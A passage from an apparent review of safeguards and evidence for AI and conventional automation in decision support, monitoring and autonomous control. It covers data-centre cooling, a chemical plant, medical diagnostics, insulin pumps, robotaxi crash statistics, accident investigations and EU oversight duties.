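Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for the new system. Six of them take over things that an operator could do when the AI only gave advice (the left-hand column is inferred from the operators' role):

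| What an operator could do under decision support | Safeguard under autonomous control |
|---|---|
| Reject a doubtful recommendation | The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| Check a recommendation against the plant's limits | The AI checks the operators' list of limits, then the local control system checks its own |
| Notice that something had gone wrong | Software continuously looks for breaches of the limits |
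| Undo a bad change | The system automatically switches to a neutral state after a breach |
| Carry on without the AI | Conventional rules stay available as a backup |
| Ignore the AI | Operators can override it or switch it off at any time |

The remaining two are constant communication between the cloud and the data centre and a smooth transfer when control returns to the conventional rules. Neither matters much if a person makes every change by hand.

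Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings. The check by the local control system is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it still works if the AI in the cloud proposes something absurd.

Under autonomous control, the savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, according to Google's own figures, which use the data centres' past performance as the baseline. Both figures are lower than the 40% under decision support. The narrower range of settings could explain the difference, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such savings figures are not always directly comparable.

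*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later and much better designed experiment, which tested a similar algorithm on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, in this case for using the least energy. The AI and a conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. The developers ran the test themselves, and it did not cover the hottest and coldest months, but alternating days makes it unlikely that a spell of mild weather explains the savings.

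This AI had to obey 59 rules about its actions, such as the permitted range of a setting, and software could guarantee that it did. Another 24 rules concerned the results of those actions, such as water temperatures, and the AI could only predict whether an action would break them. It sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of these rules were too strict, and the engineers had to revise them with the building managers, who had never needed to write down their rules so precisely.

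*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two buildings as a case of reinforcement learning but not Google's data centres, because no public primary source establishes that Google's controller uses it. Luo and colleagues call the two algorithms similar. The distinction hardly matters for the question of roles, since both systems use neural networks trained on data and act without approval.

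### Two valves in a chemical plant

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and a change in the weather could upset the balance. Conventional automation had never controlled the column well, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

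The equipment maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, gave this job to a reinforcement-learning controller. They trained it on a simulator, because learning by trial and error on a real column could ruin a batch or cause an accident. They then checked its behaviour against past and live plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, describes a further six months in which the AI recommended settings and operators entered those they accepted, before it took control.

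In the first live test, in early 2022, the AI ran the valves for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people only had to monitor it and that all the product was good enough to ship. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments. Yokogawa (2023) adds that over the following year the AI used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level in this column. The figure doesn't cover steam used elsewhere in the plant.

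The AI has run the column for more than four years without model-related problems, according to an ENEOS manager. Rules limit what it can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations, work independently of it. Operators watch the process and can switch the AI off. No outside researchers appear to have checked these results.

Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they weren't worried about the AI because they could always return to normal operation. Yet one of them recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who saw the AI moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of and asked if they could stop it. An operator who has to ask permission may lose the minutes needed to step in, so a plant should decide beforehand who may stop the AI.

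The fallback has a more serious weakness. In normal operation, an experienced person adjusted these two valves by hand. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators therefore applies directly, especially as ENEOS says it became interested in AI partly because experienced staff were retiring.

### Diagnosis with no doctor to check it

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites. It was the first automatic examination for diabetic eye damage that American regulators authorised. Staff who weren't eye specialists photographed the patients' eyes. Among 819 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The company that made the system, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial, but an independent centre supplied the reference diagnoses.

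If such a system examined 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 had disease serious enough to refer, it would find 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would give 752 people the all-clear, including the 26 it missed, so about one in 29 all-clears would be wrong.

The system examines only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinal damage. It uses a specified camera and can only refer the patient or recommend another test in a year. Its learned components detect signs of disease in the photographs and don't change between updates. If the photographs are too poor, the patient has to see a specialist, so bad lighting in the clinic can make the system much less convenient. In Abràmoff's trial, the system could analyse the photographs of about 96% of patients. Beede and colleagues (2020) found that a different system, from Google, rejected 21% of the images from clinics in Thailand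 during its first six months.

Patients who are not examined by the machine often get no examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous eye examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, and 64% of those with an abnormal result then saw a specialist. In the second group, 22% completed the examination. If the 200 ill patients in the example behaved in the same way, about 111 would see a specialist after an AI examination, compared with 44 if everyone were referred directly. An imperfect test can therefore do more good than a perfect one that most patients skip, although adults may keep more of their appointments than these young people did.

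Automatic reporting of chest X-rays is less established. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, got European approval in 2022 to write final reports on X-rays that it classifies as normal. All the others, including doubtful ones, go to a radiologist, who therefore doesn't check for abnormal X-rays that the software has wrongly reported as normal. Oxipit says that the software made no clinically relevant errors in its pilot programmes. The company starts each installation with an audit of the hospital's past images and a period of supervised use.

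Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, without letting it affect their care. It correctly identified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but classed only 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays by itself, made up of those 120 and the ten abnormal ones it missed, one of which had a critical finding. A hospital that knew only the sensitivity would expect far fewer wrong reports than 8%. That percentage would be lower among healthier patients, since almost three-quarters of these X-rays were abnormal. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities, though some were probably too minor to mention.

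Surgical robots have little autonomy to evaluate. Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* that surgeons still control every movement of most authorised surgical robots. About 6% can propose a plan, carry it out after the surgeon approves it, and adjust it during the operation without further approval, which is the most autonomy any commercial surgical robot has.

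### Insulin pumps that are mostly not AI

Automated insulin delivery has much better evidence than any of these systems, but most of it concerns conventional automation. In a typical system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and a pump adjusts the insulin. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one such system, Control-IQ, in a six-month randomised trial with 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% for people using Control-IQ and stayed at 59% for people using a sensor and pump without automatic control.

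Control-IQ predicts glucose levels with equations that engineers wrote. It gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour, and it returns to the patient's preset insulin rates if it loses the sensor signal. The patient monitors the system, responds to its alarms and still tells it about meals. Because no doctor is present and a sleeping patient can't respond quickly, the limits on each dose matter more than the patient's ability to stop the system.

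Some newer pumps adapt to the patient. One, called a bionic pancreas, starts with only the patient's weight and then adjusts its dosing to the patient's readings. In a 13-week randomised trial with 219 people (Russell and colleagues, 2022), it lowered average blood glucose more than standard care did. But engineers also wrote the rules it uses to adapt, so it is a borderline case between conventional automation and AI.

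Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate a conventional controller. In a short trial with 15 adults, the network kept their glucose in the target range 86% of the time and the original controller 87%. This shows that a learned controller can match a programmed one for a short time under supervision. The years of experience with programmed pumps don't show how a learned controller would behave in rare situations, such as when a sensor fails during a fever.

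### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis within mapped areas of several American cities. If a car encounters something it can't handle, it can stop or request guidance from remote staff, but nobody is assigned to watch each car and brake when needed. At city speeds, a remote supervisor would usually brake too late.

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund, did its own analysis of 2021 to 2024, summarised in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A third comparison, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims; *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability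 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% lower |
| | | Crashes with injury | 81% lower |
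| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% lower |
| | | Claims for bodily injury | 92% lower |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large.

Crash rates for autonomous vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies report nearly every minor collision and human drivers do not. About a third of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

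In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the problem by reading the companies' crash reports and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. They admit that such judgments are subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one. Their result for injuries is almost the same as Waymo's, which is reassuring, although both analyses rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports.

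The IIHS results also vary a lot by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. A single national percentage is therefore not enough to predict how Waymo's crash rate will compare with the human rate in a new city.

Critics also dispute which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this standard is far too low. Compared with people in the newest cars, which have modern safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers isn't possible yet because nobody knows how many miles they drive.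 But if removing impaired drivers cut the human injury rate by a third, Waymo's rate would still be about 60% lower, even without the correction for unreported crashes.

Streetsblog's objection is stronger as a point about policy. A city that wants far fewer deaths could also lower speed limits or improve public transport, and the crash comparison doesn't test robotaxis against either.

The comparison is also limited because the human figures exclude motorways and don't adjust for time of day, and the cities in the data get hardly any snow. Most importantly, the results cover only Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only operators that publish their mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, but they couldn't calculate its crash rate. A regulator that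 applied Waymo's record to another company's cars would be assuming a similarity that nobody has measured.

### Aircraft that land themselves

Emergency automatic landing is an example of autonomous control without AI. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, is for small aircraft with a single pilot, who may become ill. A passenger presses a button, or the system starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. Autoland then chooses an airport with a suitable runway and weather, informs air traffic control, lands and stops the engine. The pilot can switch it off at any time. Autoland follows programmed rules, so its record provides no evidence about learned software. That record is also very short, because the first landing in a real emergency was in December 2025, near Denver.

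In experiments, learned software has flown the US military's X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in practice dogfights, with safety pilots on board who could take over. No aviation authority appears to have certified a learned system to control a passenger aircraft in ordinary service. Aviation's long experience with autonomous control therefore comes almost entirely from systems that don't use AI.

### What a clean record can prove

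A system that has never had an accident may just not have run for long enough. Suppose that accidents happen at a constant rate of *r* per hour and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of no accident in *n* hours is then

P(no accident) = e^(−*rn*)

The 95% upper bound on the hourly rate is the rate *r* at which the chance of a clean record over *n* hours, e^(−*rn*), is 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rn* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

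The chemical plant's first test ran for 840 hours (35 days) without a manual takeover. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate is 3/840 per hour, so the test could not rule out one takeover every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without a reported problem, roughly 35,000 hours, lowers the bound to one problem every 11,700 hours, or about 16 months, if the plant ran throughout and staff noticed and reported every problem.

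The same formula works for miles. Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or death in three of its cities, and it reports a 100% reduction for each of them:

| City | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles (3/*n*) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo is clearly better than human drivers on this measure. In Austin it only just passes, and it would narrowly fail with the stricter two-sided interval that Waymo uses. In Atlanta, the data don't rule out a rate well above the human one.

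Death rates are even harder to estimate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their study period, but 50 million miles without one gives an upper bound of six per 100 million miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record was compatible with a death rate several times the national average. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have since been involved in at least one fatal crash, so the calculation, which assumes no deaths, no longer applies to its full mileage.

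Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure of an airliner system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by operation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than any test programme can fly.

The formula is also too optimistic for most AI, because the hours aren't really independent. A thousand cars with the same software will make the same mistake when a city installs an unfamiliar traffic signal, so a million miles in familiar conditions may be very little evidence of how they will handle it. Updates also make a long record less informative. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so its three-month record covers dozens of slightly different controllers, each of which ran only briefly.

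A system's average safety record can improve while the risk of a catastrophe grows. A robotaxi company might prevent hundreds of ordinary crashes a year, but one faulty update could still cause crashes across its whole fleet in a single afternoon, and its crash rate up to then would not reveal that risk.

A separate fallback is the practical way around this. If the chemical plant's AI gave a dangerous command once every 11,700 hours, and its interlocks failed to block one such command in 1,000, a dangerous command would get through about once in 11.7 million hours, or 1,300 years. This calculation holds only if the two fail independently, which they would not if a broken level sensor gave both a false reading. But engineers can test an interlock as often as they like, whereas they would have to wait years for the AI's next dangerous mistake.

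## Accident and incident investigations

Mileage and running hours can be used to measure how often an autonomous system fails, but not how a failure develops. Accident investigators try to establish what the machine did, what the person could see and how much time was left to respond. They have done this in great detail for cars, aircraft and a power grid. For AI advice in medicine, the public evidence is mostly short incident reports, most of them written by manufacturers.

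### Decision support: reports about medical devices

American manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days if they learn that a moderate- or high-risk device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone else can report voluntarily. Researchers searched the FDA's public database of these reports for January 2015 to October 2021 and found 266 events involving devices that they could confirm used machine learning. They assigned each event to one main cause:

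| Main cause | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data or faulty data | 218 | 82% |
| The algorithm made an error | 25 | 9% |
| The user chose wrong settings or made a similar mistake | 11 | 4% |
| Someone used the device against its instructions | 7 | 3% |

The few remaining events were mostly other software faults.

In 203 of the 218 events that make up the 82%, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault. Scans stopped halfway, parts broke off, and scanner arms moved unexpectedly and sometimes hit patients. Only the other 15 events involved data with errors that could have misled an algorithm, such as an image with part of the breast cut off.

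A single model of mammography machine also accounts for 184 of the 266 events. Without it, input problems would make up roughly 41% of the remaining 82 and algorithm errors about 30%. The original figures therefore reflect one machine's hardware more than AI. Not all the devices are decision support, since 28 events involved patient monitors.

Problems with use were rare but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 harmed a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). The reporting rules probably explain part of this difference. A manufacturer has to report a broken scanner even if nobody was hurt, but a doctor who misreads a result has little reason to tell anyone if it had no consequences.

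The clearest cases of harmful advice involve a home ECG device that detects irregular heart rhythms. Five people reported that it showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. One, who had a completely blocked heart artery, wrote, "I delayed going because of this and probably suffered more damage." Another got the same result but called an ambulance two minutes later.

The device may have worked correctly, because a heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack. An accuracy study would then count the output as correct. According to the label, the device did not detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. But a person with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean nothing is wrong, and a warning beside the result would be more useful than one in the manual. These are the patients' accounts, and nobody established how much the delay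 mattered.

Two reports describe deaths in which the device's role is uncertain. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, which then failed to show a leaking heart valve. This delayed treatment, but the effect of the delay is unknown. In the other, an anonymous person blamed a death on insulin software that lowered patients' blood sugar too quickly, but the manufacturer couldn't confirm the events.

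In another insulin case, a user gave the dose the software recommended but not the carbohydrate it recommended with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. Experiments that score advice only as accepted or rejected would miss this kind of mistake.

### Monitoring: a silent alarm in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. The trouble began in the Ohio control room of the utility FirstEnergy, whose alarm system was conventional automation. A joint US–Canadian task force reconstructed the afternoon:

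| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled without warning the operators |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server and then its backup failed |
| 15:05 | A major power line sagged into a tree and disconnected |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines disconnected |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnected, and the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop |

The operators' screens still worked, though slowly, and without alarms the afternoon seemed normal. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but the operators had no alarms to confirm the reports. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed. They restarted the servers but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

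The regional coordinator should have been a backup, but an analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of its main analysis tool to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. Two monitors were out of action for much of the same afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

The operators had 51 minutes between the alarm failure and the loss of the first of these lines, and another hour before the collapse, but they didn't know they needed to act. The task force calculated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the blackout. It criticised FirstEnergy for having no procedure for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working, or for testing those tools after repairs. Bainbridge had suggested "alarms on alarms" 20 years earlier to deal with unnoticed alarm failures.

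### Monitoring: a camera that rated a distracted driver as attentive

A more recent monitoring failure involves Ford's BlueCruise, which steers cars and controls their speed on certain motorways, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. The car is an autonomous controller, and a camera on the steering column monitors the driver who supervises it. Two BlueCruise crashes within eight days in early 2024 killed three people in stationary vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

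The camera system warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, the car travelled about 167 metres. The driver looked at the central screen for four of those seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

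The car had warned the San Antonio driver twice, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a driver-monitoring system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period, and to restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. By that standard, the driver would probably have counted as distracted.

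Camera systems like this usually use learned models to recognise eyes and head positions, but in San Antonio the fault was in a programmed rule. The camera tracked the driver's glances well enough for investigators to reconstruct them, so a better neural network would not have stopped the timer from restarting.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, exposed a different weakness. The driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The driver-monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds. But a picture from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same model of car with a phone in that position, and the system consistently classified him as looking at the road.

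Other safeguards offered little protection at these speeds. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, to avoid braking for a sign or a bridge. Automatic emergency braking was still available, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current technology to react in such conditions. Avoiding a stopped car therefore depended almost entirely on the driver, and the owner's manual didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

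The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and linked it to overreliance on the automation. The agency recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

### Autonomous control: Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the car to supervise it. Systems like this use learned models to recognise objects, while Uber's emergency braking followed programmed rules. The NTSB's investigation gives this sequence (the 0.2-second entry follows from the braking rules):

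| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification, including to "other" and bicycle, and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
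| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| About 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator steers | Starts to steer |

The changes in classification were so damaging because the software discarded an object's previous movements each time it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

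The car had enough room to stop. It was more than 100 metres away when it first detected the woman, and at the software's maximum braking, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, plus some distance while the braking builds up. The system identified the danger too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only reduce the force of a crash.

Uber suppressed braking because it feared false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. Ford accepted a similar trade-off with its cruise control. This trade-off can be reasonable if something else handles real emergencies, but Uber had stopped assigning a second operator and gave the remaining one no alert when the suppression began. It had also disabled the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

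The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. Transport Topics reports that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the collision. Uber had a camera facing her but rarely checked its operators' recordings. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. However, experiments on automation suggest that people monitoring a machine that usually works are likely to stop watching carefully.

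According to Nation Thailand, the official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of visual distraction. Investigators also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It also restored Volvo's safety systems and the second operator.

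### Autonomous control: Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which an AI system was driving with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxi hit her, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other car before the impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi couldn't have predicted the accident and that it slowed slightly just before hitting her.

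The software made its worst errors after the car hit the woman. It failed to locate her, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. It therefore tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is normally a good fallback because it gets a damaged car out of traffic. Here it was safe only if the software had located the woman correctly, and because it hadn't, pulling over injured her further.

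A driver would probably have known that a person had just disappeared under the car. Remote staff could not study the situation and intervene in the few seconds they had. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay still after such a collision. A stationary car may block traffic or an ambulance, but wrongly staying still is usually easier to correct than wrongly moving.

The public account depends heavily on investigations that Cruise paid for. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his 2024 analysis on Exponent's technical report and a longer report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which focused on who knew what and whom they told. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. Cruise acknowledges that the state's reasons included the company's alleged failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the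 crash.

### Autonomous control without AI: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added conventional software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On the Indonesian flight, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off. The pilots had several conflicting warnings about speed, altitude and a possible stall, but no indication that MCAS was pushing the nose down, and their manuals didn't describe the system. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed worked only on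 aircraft with an optional display, which theirs lacked.

Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. A different crew had done so the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely after an extra pilot in the cockpit helped them. Boeing had assumed that any crew would respond correctly within a few seconds, but its tests hadn't reproduced all the warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

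After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. A stop switch is therefore inadequate if people can use it only when it is too late to recover.

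Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and never to push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up. These accidents provide no evidence about how often learned software makes mistakes. But an AI controller that depended on one sensor could fail in the same way, however well its developers had trained it.

### The cases compared

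| Role and case | First fault | How it stayed hidden | Time to harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support: home ECG (AI) | User took a normal rhythm to rule out a heart attack | The result looked reassuring | Not recorded | Design for likely misreadings |
| Monitoring: Ohio control room (conventional) | Alarm software stalled | Silence looked normal | 1 hour 52 minutes | Tell operators when alarms fail, and test them after repairs |
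| Monitoring: Ford's driver camera (probably AI, with programmed rules) | Short glances restarted the timer; a phone counted as the road | The system rated the drivers as looking at the road | Seconds | Add up short glances and detect phone use |
| Autonomous control: Uber (AI, with programmed braking rules) | Software misclassified the woman and failed to predict her path | No alert until about 0.2 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds | Keep tracking history, restore backup braking, supervise operators |
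| Autonomous control: Cruise (AI) | Software lost the woman's position after impact | Nobody was in the driver's seat | Seconds | Keep the car still |
| Autonomous control: 737 MAX (conventional) | One sensor gave a false reading | Pilots didn't know about MCAS and had conflicting warnings | 6 to 11 minutes from take-off | Compare two sensors and limit MCAS |

The learned part of a system was rarely the whole problem. Uber's software misclassified the woman, but programmed rules then discarded data on her movements and delayed the braking. Ford's programmed timer did not respond to a pattern of glances that the camera had recorded. The Cruise case is the only one in which the published findings point mainly to errors in how the software perceived its surroundings. Six cases can't establish a general pattern, especially as two involve no AI, but they are a reason to examine the rules around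 a model as closely as the model itself.

### Why crashes are investigated and bad advice usually isn't

A car crash is obvious and leaves damage and often recorded data. Harm from a medical AI's bad advice is harder to recognise because the patient was usually ill already and a clinician made the final decision. The official instructions for most advisory devices also make the clinician responsible, even when the device is wrong. A hospital that reviews a missed cancer may therefore record a radiologist's error without asking what the AI had shown.

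*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists further reasons why problems with medical devices go unreported. Staff may not connect the harm with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work in places where reporting is uncommon. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports in the analysis of machine-learning devices, so most descriptions came from companies with an interest in how the events were explained.

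According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had received reports about 36 of the 691 devices examined (5.2%). The 489 reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may be very safe, hardly used, or involved in harm that nobody connected with them.

A large number of reports is equally hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) examined reports about some 950 devices and found the reporting system insufficient for judging safety. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, but many of the malfunctions resulted from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The analysis of 266 events excluded blood glucose meters because their approval documents contained no evidence of machine learning. How an analysis defines AI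 can therefore change its count by hundreds of incidents.

A simple model shows how counts could put the roles in the wrong order:

Reported incidents = harmful events × share noticed × share linked to the system × share reported

Incident counts can't show whether AI is more dangerous when it gives advice or when it has autonomous control, because no one knows what share of the harm from each role gets reported. In a hypothetical example, advice harms 1,000 people. Hospitals notice 20% of these cases, connect 10% of those with the AI, and report half of the connected cases, which produces ten reports. Autonomous control harms 50 people, and all 50 cases are noticed. Investigators connect 90% of them with the system and report all of those, which produces 45 reports, more than four times as many from a twentieth of the harm. Even complete counts would need adjusting for how often people use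 each kind of system.

The same problem affects comparisons between systems in the same role. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla told American regulators of 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, which learned of 83% of its cases this way. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from investigators. The NTSB concluded that such crashes are probably underreported.

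Without Ford's help, the police and investigators couldn't have established that BlueCruise was on. They might then have recorded both crashes as ordinary distracted driving. The NTSB wants regulators to require cars to record when partial automation is on, what warnings it gives and when it develops a fault. A hospital would need a similar record of what the AI recommended, when the clinician saw it and what the clinician then did.

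## What regulators require for each role

Laws and guidance show what officials expect people to do about a faulty AI system, but not whether people can do it. None of the main rulebooks sorts systems into decision support, monitoring and autonomous control. The EU adapts one set of oversight duties to each system. American medical law depends heavily on whether a clinician can check the system's advice, while aviation and nuclear regulators rank systems by how much they do without a person.

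### The EU's oversight duties

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

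The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act has no examples for the three roles, but the duties might apply like this:

| The overseer must be able to | Decision support: skin lesion classifier | Monitoring: sepsis alert | Autonomous control: gas turbine's fuel valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know which lesions it often gets wrong | Know how many cases it misses, and notice if data stops arriving | Know its operating limits, and see both its commands and the turbine's response |
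| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Examine a lesion properly even if the tool calls it benign | Keep checking patients who have no alert | Keep checking a turbine that has run well for months |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 80% means | Know that most alerts may be false | Tell a deliberate adjustment from a fault |
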